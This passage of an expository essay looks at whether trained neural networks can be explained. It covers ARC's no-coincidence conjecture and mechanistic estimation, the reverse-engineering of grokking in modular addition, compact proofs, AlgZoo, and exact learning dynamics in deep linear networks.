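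The results therefore support only a limited version of claim 3, which says that no feasible search finds an explanation. They concern searches that use the weights alone, and mostly searches for small circuits. An explanation doesn't have to identify the smallest circuit, just as a mechanic can explain how a car brakes without finding the fewest parts that would stop it. The difficulty also doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. Claim 4, that humans could not grasp an explanation if they had one, is unaffected because the results measure how hard it is to find a list of neurons, not how hard it is to understand the list.

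### Several right answers for one network

The four-neuron network also has more than one explanation, a problem that would remain even if searching took no time. Neurons A and B detect the two cases in which one input is 1 and the other is 0. Neurons C and D count the 1s and cancel the total when there are two. These are different algorithms of the same size, and each accounts for the network's output on all four possible inputs. A single neuron can also have more than one reading: A outputs 1 exactly when "x and not y" is true, which is also exactly when x is greater than y.

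Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data don't determine a single value for it. Explanations of networks are often non-identifiable too. The problem arises whether researchers pick out a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. Researchers who listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions found several circuits, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that fitted equally well.

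We can understand something that has several correct explanations, just as we can understand Pythagoras's theorem, which has many proofs. Having several explanations becomes a problem when they agree on the tested cases but differ on others. Suppose the inputs are x = 2 and y = 1. A and B alone total 1, so the explanation based on them predicts an output of 1. C and D alone total 3 − 4 = −1, so the explanation based on them predicts 0. The whole network's total is 0, and its output is 0. The explanation based on A and B also implies that switching off D should make no difference, but it makes the output wrong when both inputs are 1.

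Further tests of this kind show that the network does both things and adds the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for explanations requires such an account. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer, and they argue that the ideal explanation is unique. Their standard excludes "A and B" as an account of the whole network. But it can't distinguish the two readings of A, because they give identical activations on ordinary inputs. Some ambiguity may therefore be harmless until the inputs change.

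For claim 3, having several valid explanations partly helps, because researchers are more likely to find one when there are many. But they then need more tests to learn how far they can trust the one they find. Having several explanations is not evidence for claim 4, since anyone can follow both explanations of this network.

### Whether a surprising behaviour must have a reason

So far there has always been an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that would account for this: outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of the expected 10, mathematicians would assume there was a reason, even before they had a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture. The Center, which does theoretical research on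 AI safety, wants to apply the idea to trained networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than one with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the weights explained it.

The conjecture is about logic circuits, which are arrangements of gates that each operate on a few bits. In a reversible logic circuit, no gate turns two different inputs into the same output, so one can also run the circuit backwards. A reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

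For n = 10, the strings have 30 bits, and about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases would be 1,024. The chance of there being none, as property P requires, would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have P. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

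The conjecture is that there is always a reason, that someone could write it down in a reasonable space, and that a computer could check it quickly. More exactly, it posits a single fast program, the verifier, whose inputs are a logic circuit and an advice string. The advice string is any string of bits that somebody offers as a reason why the circuit has P. The verifier has to meet two conditions:

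- For every circuit with P, there is an advice string that makes the verifier accept, and its length is at most some fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

The first condition allows no exceptions, however contorted the circuit, and the second prevents the verifier from accepting everything. Together they require the advice to use something that most random circuits lack. If the conjecture is true, any circuit with a property as surprising as P has it for a reason that somebody could check.

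A reason in this sense is weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 different cases now matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance, so P holds with a probability of about 37 percent. The verifier should accept this observation as a reason, because some of these circuits have P and there may be no further explanation. It will therefore also accept some similar circuits that lack P. A verifier that never accepted a circuit that lacks P would prove that NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The Center's conjecture is much weaker, and so more plausible.

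The argument relies on random reversible circuits behaving like random scramblers. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it very likely that only a tiny fraction of them have P, and accepts that if more of them did, P would not be an outrageous coincidence. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

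Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a reason exists, not that anyone can find it. The maker of a circuit, for example, can use cryptography to disguise how it works. The original design and the random numbers used to disguise it could serve as the advice string, but nobody else could feasibly recover them. If true, the conjecture would therefore rule out one possible ground for claim 3, namely that there is nothing to find, but it wouldn't refute the claim. It wouldn't affect claim 4, because an advice string needn't be readable.

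### Random neural networks as a test case

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing the conjecture's logic circuits with neural networks, to bring it closer to real systems. This requires random networks that behave like random functions, since otherwise an odd-looking behaviour might not be surprising. Many ordinary random networks don't behave this way. If the neurons replace negative sums with zero, a deep network's outputs for different inputs grow more alike with every layer. The outputs usually grow less alike if the neurons instead apply tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

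Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs of very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve of inputs. ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, meets this condition if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. The derivation uses an approximation that ignores some smaller effects of finite width.

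Their version of P is that no input made of n values of +1 or −1 gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As written, this property doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ inputs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so on average one input per network gives such an output. If the outputs were independent, about 37 percent of random networks would have the property by chance, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99 percent of random networks. Looking at only half of the output numbers should fix the statement, because on average 2^(n/2) inputs would then make all the numbers in that half negative, and a random network with no such input would be very rare.

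Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. They say that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviours produce detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits can be common and people should expect them inside AI models. The second inference is too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with P. A few exceptions would refute it, and they might look nothing like the circuits that training produces.

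### Explanations that a program can use

The Alignment Research Center's later work is more directly about finding explanations. It starts with sampling, the usual way to learn how often a model does something, which means running the model on random inputs and counting. Sampling works badly for rare events. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that sounds an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating how often the alarm sounds would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

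A mechanistic estimate is a prediction deduced from a network's weights without running the network on sample inputs. For example, a neuron might have weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.3.

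The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some estimating program does at least as well as sampling with a similar amount of computation. The program may use an explanation of the network that is at most a fixed multiple of the network's length. The same explanation has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation for a single question could just state the answer.

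The program also has to be mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this word but doesn't formally define it, so the principle isn't fully exact. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the program then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return only 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the other inputs should behave the same way.

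One version of the principle directly contradicts claim 3, at least for this kind of explanation. According to this version, every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that runs alongside it, takes about as long, and produces an adequate explanation. Training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as much computation as training alone. This is compatible with the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues, because the explaining procedure has a record of the training as well as the weights, and it doesn't have to find the smallest circuit.

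But these explanations are meant for a program, and the Center acknowledges that one could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The Center expects, but doesn't prove, that networks will in general contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. This comes close to accepting claim 4 for complete explanations. However, the Center says it doesn't seek readable explanations mainly because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be readable.

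The Center's main published result so far is for random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends the single-neuron calculation to whole networks. After one layer, the activations no longer follow bell curves exactly and are no longer independent. The method therefore calculates, layer by layer, the average activations, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, at higher settings, similar statistics for groups of three or four. The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomial rules, but the experiments used the more common rule of replacing negative values with zero.

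In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs.

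This is progress on estimation, but random networks are the easy case for explanation, because training hasn't put anything into them and the explanation can be left blank. Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling in very deep or very narrow random networks, and they describe trained networks as a key challenge that will probably require the training record. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random as training goes on. The general conjecture is much stronger, and in *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls its research agenda "an ambitious bet". The conjecture implies that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies,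 without making them play.

The method also gives an idea of what an explanation meant for a program to use looks like. A mathematician can learn how the method works from one paper. But a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three, and nobody would learn much by reading a statistic for each.

### Explanations that people can grasp

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism requires much more of an explanation, because people have to be able to understand it. An unreadable advice string could satisfy the Center's verifier, but it wouldn't count as an explanation under the Principle. The Principle doesn't guarantee that people could find the explanations quickly, however. It denies claim 4 and leaves claim 3 open, and the reverse is true of the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle.

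Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the Principle on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above a certain level can similarly understand whatever a comparable mind can. The analogy is weakened by the difference between running a program and understanding it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

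Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that if even the weak form of their Principle is false, interpretability researchers should consider changing direction. The Center's programme could continue in that case, since it never depended on human readers. If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, the Center says it might lose confidence in its own kind of explanation and change course. People could still explain particular behaviours, because the failure of a rule about every circuit doesn't show that any particular network lacks a readable explanation. No theorem yet measures what a person can follow, so the evidence on claim 4 has to come from attempts to explain trained networks.

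## Small networks taken apart completely

Understanding a single trained network would refute the claim that training always produces something people can't understand. Small networks trained on one mathematical task are the easiest to understand, because researchers can try every possible input and already know the right answers. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

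Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where the count starts again from zero at a certain number. Here that number is 113, so 50 + 80 is 130, and taking away 113 leaves 17. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, and has roughly 227,000 weights. An attention layer combines information from different places in the input, and a layer of 512 ordinary neurons follows it.

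The team trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had only memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking. A memorised table has no entries for unseen pairs, so by the end the network must have had a general method that nobody had given it.

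### Addition by rotation

On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, turning the pointer from 0 by 50 marks and then by another 80 takes it past the starting point to mark 17. The network does the equivalent on five dials at once. Adding one to a number moves the five pointers by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies.

On the dial with steps of 14, the number 50 is at 700 marks, or six full turns and 22 marks. The number 80 is at 1,120 marks, or nine full turns and 103 marks. Adding 22 and 103 gives 125, which is one full turn and 12 marks. The number 17 is also at 12 marks, because 17 × 14 is 238, or two full turns and 12 marks.

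The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of the pointer's angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. If w is the angle for a step of one, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

On this dial, the cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80. The cosine for the total is therefore 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79, and the sine is 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53, or about 0.62. The final weights then compare this position with that of every possible answer c:

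cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The right answer, 17, scores 1, and every other answer scores less. But 25 is only one mark away on this dial and scores 0.998, so a little noise could push it above 17. The other dials prevent this. On the dial with steps of 35, for example, 25 is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 17 would total 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

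### The evidence in the weights

Any list of 113 values is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies of appreciable strength in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. The weights leading from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 percent of the whole in size.

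The team also tried to reproduce the network's outputs, which are about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of the 113 possible values of a, b and c. A sum of five cosines, each with one adjustable number, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the scores.

A pattern in the weights could still be irrelevant to what the network does, so the team tested this by altering the network. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while keeping only the key frequencies cut the error by 70 percent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency closely matched the activations. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values raised the error by only 3 percent and did not change the accuracy. When the team blocked the ten wave patterns, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

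This refutes the simplest version of the argument from opaque training. Training set the weights through the usual blind adjustments, yet anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method they carry out. Claim 2, that no short description exists, is also false of this network in all but the most literal sense, since a short description captures nearly everything it does. But the researchers had the advantage of studying a network with only one task, whose mathematics people have understood for centuries, and the analysis still took what Nanda and colleagues call significant manual effort.

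### From memorising to calculating

Once the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its results on unseen pairs hardly changed, but it relied more and more on the key frequencies for the training pairs, as the general method formed alongside the memorised answers. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and the error on unseen pairs suddenly fell. The apparent leap therefore came after the network had acquired the general method.

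Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The dials need smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked this task. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers developed this into a theory of competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and experiments confirmed it.

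None of this lets anyone calculate in advance when the jump will come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), another study of modular addition, describes the learned algorithms as well explained but the training that produces them as an open problem. Harvey likewise understood the heart better than the process that had made it.

### Another algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that transformers trained on modular addition don't all use these dials in the same way. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to use the method above, which the researchers call the clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention so that it treated all positions alike, they found another method that nobody had described before.

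The new method, called the pizza algorithm, also places the numbers around a circle, but it uses the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that adds up to 6 therefore has its midpoint on the line through 3 and 9. Each total has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza.

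The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so gives no information. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close, and the network's scores for those pairs should be weak, as Zhong and colleagues found. After they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. With one circle the network got 33 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91 percent, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

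The difference comes from each network's components. The clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a pair of ordinary neurons can produce. As Zhong and colleagues increased the attention strength, networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

Most of their networks did neither in a clean form. By the team's strict test, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. The pizza algorithm is good evidence that people can understand a method they had never thought of. But because most networks failed the test, it is risky to generalise from the ones with neat explanations.

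### Turning explanations into proofs

A formula that accounts for 95 percent of the variance may still fail on inputs that matter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test: someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such a proof tests an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, because a false explanation gives a weak guarantee and a needlessly long one makes the proof long.

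They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, then copy whichever number received the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, the 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention. The team then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that used different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off, with figures averaged over the 151 networks.

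| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into parts to check only lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation (best result) | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is a clear success. It needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every possible input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs that use the explanation in the most detail give much weaker guarantees, and some of the shortest proofs guarantee almost nothing.

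A proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Each part of the network differs slightly from the explanation. In practice these small differences largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction unless somebody can show why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason. If so, some true statements about a network's accuracy have no short proof, even when its main algorithm is simple.

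In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of proof to settle a disagreement about how networks combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120, which the network has to name. One earlier team thought that the network multiplied matrices standing for the rearrangements, and another thought that it sorted the rearrangements into classes.

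Both had found real properties of the neurons, but according to Wu and colleagues, neither had shown how the neurons combine to give the answer. In the new explanation, the network represents the five objects as evenly spaced points, and each rearrangement swaps the points among themselves. A network that followed this scheme exactly would behave the same way on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so a single run would check them all. The proof then only needs to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal one.

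The team trained 100 networks. For 45 percent of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and it ran in about a third of the time that trying every pair took. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks. A proof based on the earlier explanation by classes gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks, although this may be partly because some steps in the proof were needlessly pessimistic.

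Wu and colleagues also found a weakness in the more usual tests. The researchers who proposed the explanation by classes had altered parts of a network and seen the changes they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it. Such tests can expose a wrong explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems. The case for the dials in modular addition is stronger because Nanda and colleagues also had a formula that predicted the network's scores.

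### Finding the second-largest number

Gross and colleagues suggested that estimates of what typically happens might replace worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, now takes this approach and holds that explaining a network's success means producing a good mechanistic estimate of how well the network does. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Nobody fully understands most of these networks.

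The networks that ARC has studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a memory in a few neurons. At each step, every neuron multiplies the new number and all the neurons' previous values by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. After the last number, a final set of weights turns the memory into a score for each position. The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 2 weights for the input, 4 for the memory and 4 for the scores.

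In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC wrote a version of this network by hand that always finds it, using only the weights 1 and −1. The network has two neurons, P and Q. At each step, P becomes the new number minus P plus Q, and Q becomes that same total with its sign reversed, with negative results replaced by zero in both cases. At the end, P holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and Q holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second. For the list 3, 5, the first step gives P = 3 and Q = 0. The second gives P = 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and Q = 0 because −2 is replaced by zero. The first position scores P − Q = 2 and the second scores Q − P = −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

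The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. To explain this, ARC divided all pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a fixed multiple of the first number minus a fixed multiple of the second. In four regions the multiples differ in a way that always favours the right answer. In the other two they have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The slight mismatch leaves a thin wedge of nearly equal pairs that the network gets wrong. The width of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by running the network on random lists would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

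To decide whether this is a full explanation, ARC uses surprise accounting. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone who knows nothing about its weights, this is as surprising as 1,000 heads in a row, or 1,000 bits of surprise. That person then checks 40 yes-or-no facts about the weights and deduces from them that all the answers must be right. The facts could have turned out otherwise, so they add 40 bits of surprise, but the 1,000 right answers are no longer surprising. The total is the surprise in the explanation plus any that remains once the explanation is known. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training performed in picking the weights.

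For the 10-weight network, ARC's total is also about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four memory weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which multiple is larger in each of the four regions where they differ
- 22 bits for the close match in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

ARC thinks this plausibly equals the amount of selection that training performed, since training probably had to produce that close match. Nobody has measured it directly, so even here the claim of full understanding involves some judgement.

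Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that listed them all would soon take more bits than the weights. ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries between the neurons to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were roughly as efficient as random sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network.

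### A network with 432 weights

The next network that ARC studied in depth has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC has not managed to explain it fully.

The researchers did work out some of its parts. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes on the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. For a list that begins 3, 7, 5, they go through these values:

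| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Three more neurons build on these. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These values are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the maximum fall to the second largest.

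ARC extended the idea into a network of its own design, with 22 neurons, that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99 percent of the time. It shows that people understand a good way to do the task, but it doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons and can't contain a copy of it. The researchers matched five of the trained network's neurons to something they understood. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to the rest, and nobody at ARC found what they correspond to in the handmade design. An explanation would also have to account for the trained network's mistakes, which are almost five times as common as the handmade network's.

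Another problem is that the weights only roughly follow the pattern in the table above, and the errors matter more in neurons that build on other neurons. ARC has no mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that does as well as sampling. Its matching sampling principle implies that one should exist, but ARC says finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

Readers took up the challenge in the comments on the post. One found that four neurons hold a blend of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This description accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance in the activations overall and about 95 percent in some subsets. The reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and could only partly explain how the weights produce the blend.

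Martin Keane got further. He found that the network makes no mistakes when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight. As the network reads the list, its memory moves along a spiral, and the final weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter of the size helps distinguish lists in which the largest number comes first from lists in which the second largest does. Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so no small group of neurons computes the answer alone.

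Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post, asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the activations. Keane replied that once one knows which neurons are at zero at each step, the whole calculation reduces to a series of multiplications and additions, and the scores vary mainly along two or three directions. He wasn't sure this was what Hilton had asked for, and he didn't estimate the accuracy.

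Nobody appears to have published a full explanation since. ARC has opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but only for untrained networks with random weights.

### How complete an explanation has to be

The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the 16-neuron network that ARC failed to explain, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The larger network repeats one idea at five frequencies across hundreds of neurons, whereas almost every neuron in the 16-neuron network matters to the result. The smaller network may be harder to understand because it is so small, though nobody has tested this with larger networks trained on the same task.

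The comparison also depends on what counts as full understanding. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered their network, although their single-frequency formulas closely fitted only 433 of its 512 neurons. A year later, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues mention, another team showed that the neurons in modular addition networks in effect approximate an integral by adding up samples of a curve. This explained a step that earlier accounts had treated only approximately and gave a fast way to bound the network's error. ARC mentions the modular addition work as an attempt at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's own standard.

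We already have a good explanation of the method the adding network uses. Finding out how often the network fails, or whether it fails on some rare kind of input, requires something closer to ARC's standard. But that standard doesn't require an explanation to be readable, and ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". ARC's failure with the 432-weight network is therefore evidence that complete explanations are hard to find. It is much weaker evidence that people couldn't understand one, since every part that ARC and its readers have explained so far is easy enough to follow.

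Researchers continue to have successes under looser standards. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method for rewriting small transformers as short programs that people can read. It works on simple tasks, for networks that also succeed on inputs longer than those in their training data. This selection favours the method, because a network that handles longer inputs is more likely to have learned a general rule than a collection of special cases.

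*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that does something closer to planning. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. For each square of the board, it represents its plan in groups of activations, each standing for a direction of movement. Several of its mechanisms resemble parts of bidirectional search, a classic method that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. The team claims only a partial explanation, but their work shows that people can find recognisable methods in a network trained for a much richer task than adding two numbers.

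Despite these cases, size could still be an obstacle. A large language model does an enormous number of tasks with the same weights, and most of those tasks have no textbook solution to suggest what researchers should look for. ARC argues that, since language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, fully understanding networks like those in AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right, because a complete account of the model would have to include how it does this task. But researchers may be able to explain some of the things a language model does without solving AlgZoo first.

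## Studies that watch a network learn

In one sense, very little about training is hidden, although the argument from opaque training assumes otherwise. The people who run it choose the data and the rule that updates the weights, and they can save every weight and every error at every step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the difficulty of understanding training to complexity, not opacity. Each update is simple arithmetic, but many weights change at once, and each change alters the effect of the next. For the simplest networks, mathematicians can solve the whole process exactly.

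### Strong patterns before weak ones

A deep linear network has several layers of neurons that only multiply and add. A single layer could compute the same thing, but extra layers change how the network learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the full course of training for such networks with one layer between input and output.

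Suppose such a network has to list the properties of living things. The data contain patterns, each linking certain inputs to certain outputs. The strongest might separate animals from plants, because so many properties go with that division, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The network stores each pattern in two sets of weights, one leading into the middle layer and one leading out of it. The amount it has learned, u, is the product of their sizes, and it changes at the rate

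du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

Here s is the strength of the pattern in the data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. Learning starts slowly because the slope for each set of weights is proportional to the size of the other set, and both are tiny. It speeds up as they grow and slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, its value at time t is

u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

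If the animal–plant pattern has strength 3, the bird–fish pattern has strength 1, and both start at 0.001, the network learns them on this schedule:

| Time (in units of τ) | Animals and plants | Birds and fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network nearly finishes learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. The total error therefore shows long plateaus and sudden drops, although the training rule never changes. If the middle layer has too few neurons for all the patterns, the network learns only the strongest ones. In this case, anyone with the data can predict what the network will learn and when.

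The solution assumes small updates, uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed the curves fairly closely. So did a network with nonlinear neurons, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the task.

Language models show a looser version of the same order. Barez and colleagues report that the models learn how often words and short sequences occur before they learn more complex structure, and that they acquire individual words mostly in order of frequency. The timing is largely consistent between runs with different random starting weights. Nobody has a formula like the one above for a language model, but these regularities are hard to reconcile with the idea that training arranges a network arbitrarily.

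### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Some abilities appear abruptly even in large networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one such change by following 34 transformers through training.

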